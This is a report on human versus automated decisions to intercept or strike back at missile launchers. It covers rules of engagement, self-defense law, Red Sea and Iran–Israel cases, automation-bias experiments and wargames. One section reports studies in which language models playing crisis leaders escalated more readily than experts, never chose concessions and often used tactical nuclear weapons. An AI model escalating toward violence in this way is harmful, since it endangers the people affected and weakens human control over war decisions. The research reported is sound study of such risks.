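| Weapon and target | Munition or source? | People aboard or beside it? | Over whose territory? | If the identification is wrong |
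| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trophy against an incoming rocket | Munition | None aboard; soldiers may be beside the tank | Beside the defended vehicle | A wasted countermeasure, and possibly an injured soldier |
| A tank gun that Trophy points at the shooter | Source | The shooter and anyone nearby | Wherever the fighting is, often a town | The crew may kill a bystander |
| HARM against a radar guiding a missile | Source | The radar crew | Usually the radar owner's | Friendly or neutral soldiers die |
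| Harpy searching for radars | Source | The radar crew and anyone nearby | Usually the enemy's | The drone may hit a neutral country or break a ceasefire |
| Boost-phase interceptor against a rising missile | Munition | Usually none, unless it is a crewed space launch | In or above the attacker's airspace, or above a neighbor | A destroyed space launch and possibly a war |
| Air defense against a bomber before release | Source | The aircrew | The defender's, the attacker's or international airspace | A friendly or civilian aircraft goes down |
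| Air defense against an uncrewed drone carrier | Source carrying munitions | None aboard | The defender's, if it waits | A wasted interceptor, unless the target has a crew |
| Fire on a drone pilot located by radio | Source | The pilot and anyone nearby | Either side's | A civilian may die, and the real pilot keeps flying |

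## Who may order a strike on the launcher

The person who decides to fire back can be a lieutenant, a four-star commander or a president. US practice generally requires more senior approval as the possible damage grows. A ship's crew can shoot down an incoming missile without higher approval. A theater commander can order strikes on launchers on foreign soil if Washington has authorized such strikes in advance, and only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. But the right of self-defense lets junior officers fire on an attacker without asking anyone.

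### What a unit can do by itself

*Rules of engagement* are a military's orders to its forces about when and how to use force. According to the *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a US Army guide for military lawyers, they carry guidance from the president and the secretary of defense to deployed units. They are especially useful when a commander in the field can't reach a superior.

The basic US rules, the Standing Rules of Engagement, date from June 2005. The Department of Defense (2023) released a copy with the classified parts blacked out. Two definitions determine when a unit may fire in self-defense.

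- A *hostile act* is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or people and property it has designated for protection.
- *Hostile intent* is the threat of imminent force against any of them.

Both definitions also cover force, or the threat of it, that keeps US forces from carrying out their mission. Forces "at any level" can judge that an attack is imminent, based on all the facts they know at the time. Under the rules, imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous".

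A commander who sees a hostile act or hostile intent has a right and an obligation to defend the unit, and may defend other US forces nearby. Individual soldiers may defend themselves unless their commander restricts this.

Suppose mortar shells start landing around a patrol, and the patrol's small drone finds the mortar crew two kilometers away, loading another shell. The lieutenant in charge can order the patrol's mortar to fire at the crew without calling headquarters. This is a human-ordered counterstrike, though the lieutenant may be 24 years old and have half a minute to study the drone's picture.

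Under the rules, US forces should warn attackers and give them a chance to withdraw if time allows. The response can be stronger than the attack, but its nature, duration and scope should not exceed what the situation requires. Force is justified only while the attackers keep attacking or threatening to. The patrol may pursue the crew if it drives to the next hill to fire again, but the lieutenant's claim of self-defense becomes much weaker if the crew abandons its mortar and runs.

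Senior commanders can reserve particular weapons or tactics for their own approval, so a lieutenant who may fire a mortar might need permission for an airstrike. They cannot remove a unit commander's right of self-defense. The public text defining this right sets no maximum distance and makes no exception for an attacker across a border, though the classified parts or local rules may. A junior officer could therefore lawfully fire into a neighboring country and start an exchange that both governments would have wanted to prevent.

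Other militaries give their soldiers less freedom to act in self-defense. Gaston (2017) found that most European countries base soldiers' self-defense on domestic law, which can limit how they respond to ambiguous or indirect threats. A British soldier told Gaston that this increased soldiers' risk of being killed. Patrols from two allied countries under the same mortar fire might therefore need approval from different ranks before they could shoot back.

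The US test for self-defense is hard to automate for a counterstrike. A launch is good evidence of a hostile act, but whether force is still necessary depends on what the launch crew does next, which a counterfire radar cannot detect. A shell in flight, by contrast, remains a threat until it lands or the defending gun destroys it.

### When a government can claim self-defense

A government that strikes back has to meet a higher standard under international law than the lieutenant does under the rules of engagement. The United Nations Charter generally bans the use of force between countries, but Article 51 preserves a right of self-defense if an armed attack occurs. To invoke that right against another country, a government has to show that there was an armed attack and that the country was responsible for it. The response also has to be necessary and proportionate.

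The International Court of Justice (2003), the UN court for disputes between states, counts only the "most grave" uses of force as armed attacks. The United States rejects this threshold and holds that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defense. Under the Court's test, a few mortar shells might entitle the lieutenant to fire at the mortar, but not the government to bomb the headquarters of the army that owned it.

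Lawyers also disagree about striking before an attack begins, as Leys describes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*. The legal scholar Yoram Dinstein thinks Article 51 rules out preventive force. Thomas Franck replied that no law should force a country to wait for a first strike that might be decisive. Leys adopts a middle position from an 1842 letter about the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces had destroyed. Under this standard, the need to act must be "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

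That wording is awkward for anyone who wants a person to think carefully before a strike on a launcher. The need may not be instant enough if a commander has an hour to deliberate, but a human order may add very little if there is no time to deliberate at all. Many governments avoid the difficulty by asking whether this is the last good opportunity to stop the attack. For example, a missile crew might be ready to fire at some unknown time in the next hour. A commander would then have several minutes to check the target but could not safely wait for the launch.

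Leys argues that autonomous weapons could even improve compliance with the law in a crisis, if governments give them the right rules. A machine has no crew to protect, so its owner could program it to take the first hit instead of shooting early. This is a good argument for programming machines to hold fire, but it does not support automatic counterstrikes.

### The tanker and the oil platforms

The Court's *Oil Platforms* case shows how hard it can be to prove who fired a missile, even with years to investigate. On October 16, 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the US flag, near Kuwait and injured six of its crew. Three days later, US warships radioed a warning to the people on an Iranian oil complex, waited for them to leave and destroyed two of its platforms. The United States told the UN Security Council that it had acted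 in self-defense.

The US government said Iran had launched the missile, a Chinese-made Silkworm, from territory it had captured on Iraq's Fao peninsula. Iran denied having a working launch site there. It suggested that Iraq had fired the missile, because Iraq had similar weapons and an interest in drawing other countries into the war. Iran said Iraq could have launched it from just west of the territory Iran held. If both armies could have launched from such a small area, even knowing the launch point accurately might not have shown which of them fired.

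The United States offered several kinds of evidence, and the International Court of Justice found a problem with each.

| US evidence | The Court's objection |
| --- | --- |
| Satellite and aerial images of launch sites at Fao | Not clear enough to show Iranian missile equipment |
| A Kuwaiti officer who saw the missile fly over | He spoke ten years later and had not seen the launch or the impact; the Arabic version of his statement gave no direction of flight |
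| Fragments of missiles from earlier attacks | Suggestive, but nobody had recovered fragments of this missile |
| Shipping organizations and publications that blamed Iran | Secondary reports whose original sources were unknown |
| An Iranian threat to attack the United States, three months earlier | Did not show that Iran carried out this attack |

The United States' claim failed because it had not met its burden of proving that Iran had fired the missile, so the Court did not need to decide whether Iran or Iraq was responsible. The judges also doubted that the attack was aimed at the United States, since a missile fired from more than 100 kilometers away could not have been aimed at that particular ship.

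The evidence was better in a second incident. On April 14, 1988, the frigate USS *Samuel B. Roberts* hit a mine, which injured ten sailors. Divers found other mines in the area with serial numbers that matched Iran's. The Court called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", because both sides in the war were laying mines. It accepted that mining a single warship might justify self-defense, but did not find that the US attacks on two more oil complexes four days later met the legal conditions.

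Besides proving who had attacked, the United States had to show that its strikes were necessary and proportionate. The Court found no evidence that the United States had ever complained to Iran about military activity on the platforms, although it had repeatedly complained about mines. This suggested that hitting the platforms wasn't necessary. US forces had also attacked one of the first two platforms as a "target of opportunity". The judges thought the 1987 attack might have been proportionate if the other conditions had been met. The 1988 attacks were part of a much larger operation that destroyed two Iranian frigates. The Court considered that operation out of proportion to one mine that had damaged a ship without killing anyone.

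Iran won no compensation, because the Court found that the attacks had not violated the commercial treaty Iran had sued under. Critics, including one of the judges, complained that the Court never said how much proof it required. A captain under fire also can't gather evidence as a court can. But the US government had three days before the first reply and four before the second, and it chose targets that had not launched the missile. The Court said the requirement of necessity is "strict and objective", so a commander's sincere belief is not enough. A strike ordered by software with equally high confidence and equally poor evidence would have the same legal problem.

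### The Red Sea, 2023 to 2025

From late 2023, the Houthis fired missiles and drones at merchant ships and warships off Yemen, and US warships shot many of them down. The ship's captain usually had to decide at once whether to fire. The standing rules already authorized the captain to destroy a missile heading for the ship or another US vessel nearby.

Only the president or the secretary of defense can authorize the defense of a foreign merchant ship, because under the rules, protecting foreign people and property counts as *collective self-defense*. They can authorize it in advance, so nobody has to call Washington about each missile. In the Department of Defense's *Deputy Pentagon Press Secretary Sabrina Singh Holds a Press Briefing*, from January 18, 2024, Singh said the military could not always tell which ship the Houthis had aimed at. A captain with a minute and a half to act could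 not be expected to first work out whose ship was the target.

The first American strikes on Yemen in this conflict followed a large attack on January 9, 2024. The White House's *Letter to the Speaker of the House and President pro tempore* (2024) says the Houthis had targeted US and British naval vessels with drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles. President Biden authorized a response, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin discussed options with him and with military leaders over the next two days. A defense official told CNN (2024) that on January 11 Austin ordered US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, to carry out the response. The targets included radar sites on land.

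Further coalition strikes followed on January 22 and February 3. Biden (2024) cited Article 51 in *Letter to Congressional Leaders on United States Military Operations in Yemen* and wrote that he had directed all three rounds. The February strikes hit 36 targets at 13 locations, including deeply buried weapon stores, according to a briefing transcript from Rev (2024). Missiles in a buried store are not about to hit a ship, so the legal argument for destroying them depended on earlier attacks and the threat of more.

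Between these presidential strikes, CENTCOM began hitting missiles on the ground. On the night of January 17 it struck 14 missiles on launch rails at more than a dozen locations. The next afternoon its forces identified two more, which CENTCOM (2024) described as aimed into the southern Red Sea and "prepared to launch". Navy F/A-18s destroyed them. Long War Journal's *U.S. targets Houthi anti-ship missiles in “self-defense” strikes* (2024) counts 18 missiles destroyed on their rails in four days.

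Singh called these strikes "inherently defensive in nature". She said the head of CENTCOM had the right to act when he saw a threat to US forces or commercial shipping, under standing orders from the president and the secretary. Washington had therefore given permission beforehand, and the commander judged when a particular missile met the conditions. Singh did not say whether anyone in Washington also approved individual strikes.

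Destroying a missile before launch has the military advantage of leaving nothing to intercept, but it is closer to a counterstrike than to an interception, even when the launcher has never fired. The missile is not yet in flight, and its crew may be standing next to it and may have no order to fire that day.

Over the next few weeks, the military used the same defensive label for a wider range of targets. The title of a January 31 announcement in CENTCOM's *Public Releases* describes a "self-defense strike" on drones and a ground control station. On February 22, US forces hit four drones and two mobile cruise missiles before launch, and early the next morning they shot down three drones in flight. CENTCOM reported both actions in a single statement, carried in Seapower's *Red Sea Update* (2024), that described the weapons as an imminent threat to ships. In the January 18 briefing, Singh had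 also reported that "almost all of the missile launchers" hit the night before had been destroyed.

An interception and a counterstrike could happen within a day of each other. On January 26, the destroyer USS *Carney* shot down a Houthi missile in the Gulf of Aden. Early the next day, CENTCOM announced that it had destroyed another missile in Yemen in self-defense. VOA's *US Forces Launch Attack on Houthi Anti-Ship Missile* (2024) calls the attack on the *Carney* the first time the Houthis had targeted a US warship, which conflicts with the White House account of January 9. Public accounts differed even on who had attacked whom, although the launches from Yemen were not in doubt.

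The self-defense label mattered because the US government said it was not at war with the Houthis. In an armed conflict, a launcher is generally a lawful target whether or not anyone is about to fire it. Outside an armed conflict, the government has to justify the strike as self-defense, so the claim that the missile was "prepared to launch" matters much more. The Lieber Institute's *Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2021) argues that the 2005 rules encouraged many soldiers to confuse these two justifications. At home, calling a strike self-defense also supports the president's claim to act without asking Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Strikes on Houthi Targets in Yemen Raise War Powers Issues* (2024) reports that some members of Congress disputed that authority.

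President Trump ordered a larger campaign in March 2025. In the Department of Defense's *Chief Pentagon Spokesman Sean Parnell Holds Press Briefing*, Lieutenant General Alexus Grynkewich said that US forces had hit more than 30 targets on the first day, including weapons factories, command centers and a compound where senior drone experts were located. He said the campaign differed from the Biden period in that it had a much broader set of targets and the president had delegated authority through Defense Secretary Hegseth "down to the operational commander". The month before, Hegseth had signed a directive easing constraints on airstrikes, according to the Washington Examiner's *US strikes on Houthis include ‘broader set of targets’*.

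| Action | Who authorized it | Stated reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shooting down a missile heading for a US ship | The ship's commander | Unit self-defense |
| Protecting foreign merchant ships | The president or defense secretary, in advance | Collective self-defense |
| Coalition strikes in January and February 2024 | The president | Self-defense under Article 51, and reducing the Houthis' ability to attack |
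| Strikes on missiles prepared to launch, from January 2024 | The CENTCOM commander, under standing orders | Self-defense against an imminent threat |
| Campaign from March 2025 | The president ordered it; the operational commander had delegated authority over strikes | Restoring freedom of navigation and deterrence |

In the 2025 campaign, officers below the president gained more freedom to choose what to strike, even as the targets became more varied and the strikes heavier. More consequential strikes therefore do not always need approval from higher up. Grynkewich said the delegation let commanders react faster to opportunities. A person still ordered the strikes, but the president approved the campaign rather than the strike on each launcher.

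Parnell also paraphrased Trump's warning that the United States would consider any Houthi shot at its forces a shot from Iran. Iran had armed and supported the Houthis, but the International Court of Justice held in 1986 that supplying weapons to rebels is not by itself an armed attack. Neither a radar track from Yemen nor a president's announcement can show that Iran ordered the launch.

### Military by nature

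International proposals for autonomous weapons mostly limit what a machine may target and where, without asking whether it is intercepting or striking back. In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect victims of war and promotes the laws of war, proposed banning two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, and those that target people. It suggested restricting all others through limits on

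- the types of target, for example only objects that are military by nature;
- the duration, area and scale of use;
- the situations of use, for example only where there are no civilians or civilian objects;
- human supervision, so that a person can intervene and switch the weapon off in time.

In the law of war, an object can be a military target because of its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank is military by nature, while a farmhouse becomes a target only if soldiers use it. A cruise missile and the vehicle that launches it are both military by nature, so a rule that only required targets to be military by nature would let a machine destroy either one. A ban on weapons that target people would stop a machine from aiming at a mortar crew, but might not stop it from aiming at a launch vehicle with soldiers inside.

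The target limit would still rule out some automated counterstrikes. It would bar a gun that shelled every calculated launch point, because the gun would be aiming at coordinates instead of a recognized military object. It could allow a drone with a camera that reliably recognized missile launchers. A pickup truck with rockets in the back would be a borderline target, because only its use makes it military.

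The ICRC's example of a limit, which allows automatic fire only where no civilians are present, could restrict interception more than counterstrikes. Applied strictly, it would forbid an automatic defense over a city, even though the thousands of civilians below want it there. It might still allow automatic fire against a missile launcher alone in the desert. Governments could fix this by basing the limit on whether the weapon endangers civilians instead of whether any are present.

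Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly in Geneva, under a treaty called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The treaty's group of experts works by consensus, so a single government can block agreement. Its 2025 draft text covered weapons that can identify or select targets and engage them without human intervention. That definition would cover both an automatic Phalanx and an automatic howitzer. The draft also included limits on target types, duration, area and scale similar to the ICRC's. The group's mandate ran up to a review conference scheduled for November 2026. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution that set up further consultations in New York.

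Leys found that the position papers the United States, Russia and China gave the Geneva group in 2017 and 2018 did not cover the law on when a country may start using force. The Pentagon's 2012 directive didn't cover it either. China did warn in its paper that autonomous weapons could make wars easier to start. The talks have concentrated on how machines would behave during a war, especially toward civilians. This focus leaves out the case of the false-flag rocket, in which an automated reply could accurately hit a purely military target and still start a war with the wrong country.

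A rule that separated interception from counterstrike would have to depend on what the target is doing. It might let a machine fire without a separate human order only at uncrewed objects already on their way to the defended place, and require a person to select any target on the ground. A missile still on its launcher would then need a human order, even if launch were imminent. The rule would still need an exception for boost-phase interception, where the target is in flight but may turn out to be a rocket carrying a satellite.

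### Nuclear weapons

Governments have been clearest about human control of nuclear weapons, where a mistake would be worst. On November 16, 2024, in Lima, Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the Pentagon had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end nuclear use.

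Congress wrote a similar principle into the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, which Biden signed in December 2024. The act makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. A person therefore has to act for a launch to go ahead. A system that launched unless someone stopped it, as many automatic air defenses do, would not meet the requirement.

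A bill that Senator Edward Markey and several House members introduced in 2023 would have gone further by forbidding the government to spend money on a system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. It did not pass before that Congress ended. The provision in the 2025 act states a policy and sets no penalty for breaking it, but it remains in force after a president leaves office. The Biden–Xi statement is weaker because it is not a treaty, includes no inspections, and does not legally bind either man's successor.

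The statement also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It leaves both countries free to use AI in warning systems and in the advice their leaders receive, where a false report could lead a person to order a nuclear strike. The 2022 review covers more of the process because it refers to actions that inform the decision.

A conventional interceptor that automatically destroyed a nuclear warhead would not violate any of these commitments, because the defender would not be using a nuclear weapon. But automatically firing an interceptor with its own nuclear warhead would take the decision to use a nuclear weapon away from people, even though it would still be an interception. The United States briefly deployed such interceptors in the 1970s to protect missile silos in North Dakota.

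The term "human control" does not specify which human decides. US policy refers to decisions by the president, while the Lima statement does not specify anyone. Leys gives the example of the Soviet submarine B-59, which US ships were trying to force to the surface with practice depth charges during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Its officers had been out of contact with Moscow for two days and believed they were under attack. According to Leys, they had authority to fire a nuclear torpedo without further permission from the Kremlin. The second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to consent, which under Soviet rules stopped the launch. If he had agreed, people would have controlled the decision throughout, but no one in the Soviet government would have known they were making it.

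## Whether human decision restrains escalation

People often cite Arkhipov's refusal in 1962 as an example of a person preventing a war. The general belief that human control restrains escalation combines three claims, each with different evidence.

- A person will notice that an attack is false or staged.
- A person will choose restraint after a real attack.
- Successful interception makes restraint easier.

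An officer can be good at one of these tasks and bad at another. Someone who correctly works out who fired may still order a reply that starts a war.

### Flight 655 and the five missiles

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from nearby Bandar Abbas for Dubai. A sailor on the cruiser linked the airliner to a military identification code that probably came from a different aircraft, which was still on the ground at the same airport. Crew members told the captain that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending toward the ship. He decided to fire a little under four minutes after he first heard of the aircraft as a possible threat. Two missiles destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people aboard.

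The *Vincennes* was an Aegis ship, and the Navy's investigation found that its computer had recorded the aircraft climbing steadily along a civilian air route and sending a civilian transponder code. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, treat the case as one of *algorithm aversion*, in which people reject a machine's correct output in favor of their own worse judgment. They write that Aegis had correctly identified an airliner. This slightly overstates what the system did, because the data pointed to an airliner but a person still had to draw that conclusion. The captain of a nearby US frigate, the *Sides*, tracked the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat.

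It is unclear whether an automatic mode would have spared the airliner. A rule against firing on any climbing aircraft with a civilian code would have spared it, but under a rule to fire on anything that approached the ship and did not respond to its radio warnings, the same 290 people might have been killed sooner.

The best-known case of a person doubting a machine happened on the night of September 26, 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning center near Moscow when the satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, that he did not trust the new satellite system, and that ground radars showed nothing. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently triggered the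 alarm.

Petrov's decision is weaker evidence that human decision restrains escalation than its fame suggests. Most of the details come from his own later interviews, in which he put the odds that the alarm was real at about even. He also had no power to launch anything. If he had reported an attack, more senior people would have had to believe him and give the order, and the ground radars would still have shown nothing. And the sample is biased, because nobody would be left to record a case in which an officer believed a false alarm and a nuclear war followed.

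Petrov and the crew of the *Vincennes* both judged the data by what they expected an attack to look like. The sailors were already in a gunfight and expected a fighter, so they mistook an airliner for one. Petrov expected hundreds of missiles, so a warning of only five looked false to him. Someone staging a provocation would try to match the officer's expectations. The *Vincennes* case shows how easily people in battle can convince themselves of a false threat, even when nobody is trying to deceive them.

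### An airplane quiz in nine countries

Two cases are too few to show how often people catch a machine's mistakes. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented each country's adults, except in China and Russia, where they covered only city dwellers.

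Participants looked at a picture of a military airplane and decided whether it belonged to their own country or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback they did ten test rounds, with seven or ten seconds for each picture and part of the airplane hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, and could keep their answer or change it. The researchers randomly varied three things about the advice:

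- whether it came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst;
- whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing;
- whether the advice was right.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. The predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% for those with a modest amount, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

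Changing an answer after AI advice can be reasonable, though. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. People who got every practice picture right changed their answers 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look at the picture was enough to find the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and civilians in 9.0%. In the trials where the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for differences between the groups. The cadets also changed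 their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the civilians made almost no distinction.

The same study reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and concludes that excessive distrust was much more common than excessive trust. The 45% figure is hard to interpret because the AI was right in only about half of the trials, so it covers nearly every trial with correct advice. It probably includes many in which the participant had already chosen the right answer.

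The cadets' results are encouraging for human review, but with reservations. The cadets volunteered, had done better than the civilians in practice, and took the test three years later, so training may not explain the whole difference. The measure of automation bias also leaves out anyone who made the same mistake as the machine without being prompted by it, as a tired operator might. Most importantly, the participants had a picture to check, while a counterfire radar operator who sees a false launch point has only that point to go on.

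Experience with a good machine can make people worse at checking it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An officer who has approved 200 correct launch points in a row is badly prepared to notice an error in the 201st. Patriot crews had learned to trust their system in the same way before they shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

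### Human players in wargames

Researchers mostly use wargames to study what people do after an officer correctly identifies a real attack. In these games, players make decisions in an invented crisis.

RAND, a US research institute, ran a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The players handled a conventional crisis in East Asia in which AI and autonomous weapons were widespread. They switched their weapons between levels of autonomy to show resolve, much as a driver in a game of chicken might throw away the steering wheel. The speed of the autonomous systems then led to unintended escalation. The report adds that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

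This supports keeping a person in charge of counterstrikes, but the players were people, and they chose the settings that led to the escalation. A government could reserve every counterstrike for a human order and still have a minister hand that decision to the machines during a crisis to look tough. The RAND study was also exploratory. One game can show that a sequence of events is possible, but without a comparison group it can't show how much of the escalation the machines caused.

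CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a better-controlled set of games from early 2023, which randomly varied a rival power's level of AI. This had no observable effect on the players' strategies, which tended to combine diplomacy, economic pressure and other tools. The games tested how people react to an opponent with more or less AI, not whether an automatic counterstrike is more dangerous than a human one.

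Human players often escalate without machines. In the games behind CSIS's *The Coming Storm*, most participants felt a pull to escalate once a conflict threatened to become a regional war, although they didn't expect to gain much by it. *Regional Net Assessment Amphibious Warfare Simulation* (2014), a report the Pentagon later released, describes a game in which the team playing China deliberately avoided hitting American forces, not realizing that its other attacks were already enough to bring the United States in. The American team then crossed China's own red line by striking the Chinese mainland. Both teams were trying to limit the war, and each misjudged how the other would respond.

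### People and language models in the same crisis

Several recent studies have language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, make the decisions of leaders in a crisis. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same scenario to 107 national security experts in 21 teams and, separately, to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models. A US carrier group faces a swarm of small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. In the first move, the players recommend when US forces may fire and how to use a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, the weapon has killed militia members, and the players must respond to China's reaction.

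GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 matched them on eight. GPT-3.5 was more willing than the experts to let the weapon fire automatically. Lamparth and colleagues judged both models more willing to escalate in the first move, but found no clear pattern in the second. The largest difference was in how they reached decisions. A human team can include a dissenter like Arkhipov, but when a model simulated a discussion among six advisers, the advisers hardly ever disagreed, which the researchers call "farcical harmony". Describing all the advisers as pacifists, or as aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference.

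Both models are now several generations old. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer ones, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play 21 games against each other as leaders of two nuclear powers. Each turn, they chose secretly from 30 actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Eight of the actions were concessions, and no model ever chose one. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in between 64% and 86% of its games.

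GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may also have contributed. Payne also built in accidents, in which the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one and told only that model. Two such accidents turned already extreme choices by GPT-5.2 into all-out nuclear war.

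Payne's games had no human players, so they can't show that people would have been more restrained. The rules may also matter as much as the player. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear powers with a border dispute, and let them write their own moves and set their own goals. The players found ways out of the crisis, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game escalated to nuclear use. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and say they can't tell whether the goals, the free choice of moves or the models explain the difference from Payne's results.

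An AI opponent can also affect human restraint. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a game in which human players from NATO countries faced a Russian team run by AI. The AI kept up enough pressure to influence the crisis and the players' decisions. The summary does not suggest that the AI made them more or less violent.

All these games have limits that adding players wouldn't remove. League and Dawson, who work at a US nuclear weapons laboratory, point out that human games usually have few runs and many uncontrolled variables, and that they give players a bias toward action that real life lacks. Players who have given up a day for a wargame want to act, and no one dies if they are wrong. The results also can't be checked against a real nuclear war, because nobody has fought one. None of the studies reports the comparison that would matter most here, in which similar players face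 the same staged attack, half with an automatic counterstrike and half with an officer who can wait.

### Iran's attack of April 2024

The third claim has better evidence, because real governments have had to decide how to reply after their defenses stopped most of an attack.

On April 1, 2024, an Israeli airstrike on Iran's consulate in Damascus killed 16 people, including two Iranian generals. On the night of April 13, Iran launched about 170 drones, more than 30 cruise missiles and more than 120 ballistic missiles at Israel, its first direct attack on the country. American, British, French and Jordanian forces helped Israel shoot them down. Israel said the defense stopped 99% of them. By the US count, at least nine missiles hit two airbases, which makes the figure nearer 97%, and some of Iran's missiles had failed on their own. The attack caused minor damage and killed nobody, though shrapnel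 critically injured one child.

According to press reports at the time, Israeli leaders considered striking back that night but dropped the idea after President Biden called Prime Minister Netanyahu, partly because the attack had done so little damage. Biden reportedly advised him to "take the win" and told him US forces would not join a strike on Iran. Israel waited five days and then hit an air-defense radar near Isfahan. Iran played down the damage and did not retaliate.

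Interception clearly made restraint easier. It is hard to imagine Israel striking only one radar in response if a hundred missiles had landed on its cities. Other factors helped too. Iran had told Washington through back channels that its attack would be limited, the drones took hours to reach Israel, which gave the defenders ample warning, and the United States, Israel's most important ally, was pressing it to stop. We can't tell from this case how much each factor contributed.

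### When the defense failed, and when it worked

By July 2024 the Houthis in Yemen had fired some 200 drones and missiles at Israel. Israeli and allied forces had stopped most of them, and Israel had not struck Yemen. On July 19, a Houthi drone hit an apartment building in Tel Aviv, killing one person and injuring ten. Israeli operators had spotted the drone but did not shoot at it, which the military blamed on human error. The next day Israeli jets bombed the port of Hodeidah. On July 27, after months of cross-border fire, a rocket from Lebanon killed 12 children in the Golan Heights, and Israel responded by killing a senior Hezbollah commander in Beirut.

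Israel responded more heavily to an attack that killed one person in Tel Aviv than it had to the 300 drones and missiles fired in April. Governments seem to respond more to the damage an attack does than to the number of weapons fired, and interception reduces that damage.

| Attack | Result of the defense | Harm | Reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iran on Israel, April 13–14, 2024 | Stopped nearly all of more than 300 drones and missiles | One child critically injured | A strike on an air-defense radar, five days later |
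| Houthi drone on Tel Aviv, July 19, 2024 | Saw the drone but did not fire | One dead, ten injured | Airstrikes on a port, the next day |
| Iran on Israel, October 1, 2024 | Stopped most of about 200 ballistic missiles | One Palestinian killed by debris; about 100 homes damaged in one town | Strikes on 20 locations, 25 days later |
| Iran on a US base in Qatar, June 23, 2025 | Stopped all but one of 14 missiles | No casualties | None |

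October 2024 fits the pattern less well. More missiles got through than in April, but Iran's attack still killed very few people. Israel's reply was nonetheless much larger. After more than three weeks of planning, its aircraft attacked in three waves on October 26. By US and Israeli accounts, they crippled Iran's missile production and destroyed all its long-range air-defense batteries. Iran reported five deaths and less damage. This was Iran's second direct attack in six months, and Israeli leaders had concluded that their small reply in April had not deterred Iran. They left Iran's oil industry and main nuclear sites alone, as Biden had urged, so their reply was far from the largest available.

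On June 13, 2025, Israel opened a twelve-day war with surprise strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces and commanders. On February 28, 2026, Israel and the United States began a larger war. Iran answered with missiles and drones against Israel and against American and allied bases across the region. Defenders stopped many of them, including at least 108 over Jordan, but the war continued. Neither war began as a reply to a missile attack. Interception can reduce the pressure to avenge an attack, but it does not restrain a government that has decided on war for another reason, such as stopping a nuclear program.

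Interception helped end a war when Iran attacked the base in Qatar. The United States had bombed three Iranian nuclear sites the day before. Iran warned that it would retaliate, then fired 14 missiles. The defense stopped nearly all of them, and within hours President Trump thanked Iran for the warning and announced a ceasefire. As in April 2024, the attacker had signaled that it wanted to stop. Successful interception seems to restrain escalation best when both governments already want to end the fighting.

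### Whether a shield makes its owner bolder

Critics of missile defense have long argued that a country that can stop most incoming missiles will be readier to start a fight. Suppose an enemy's salvo would kill 500 people in an undefended country, and interceptors that stop 90% of it would reduce the deaths to 50. The lower toll makes it easier for the country's leaders to hold back after an attack. But it also makes it easier for them to attack first, because they can expect fewer deaths from the enemy's reply.

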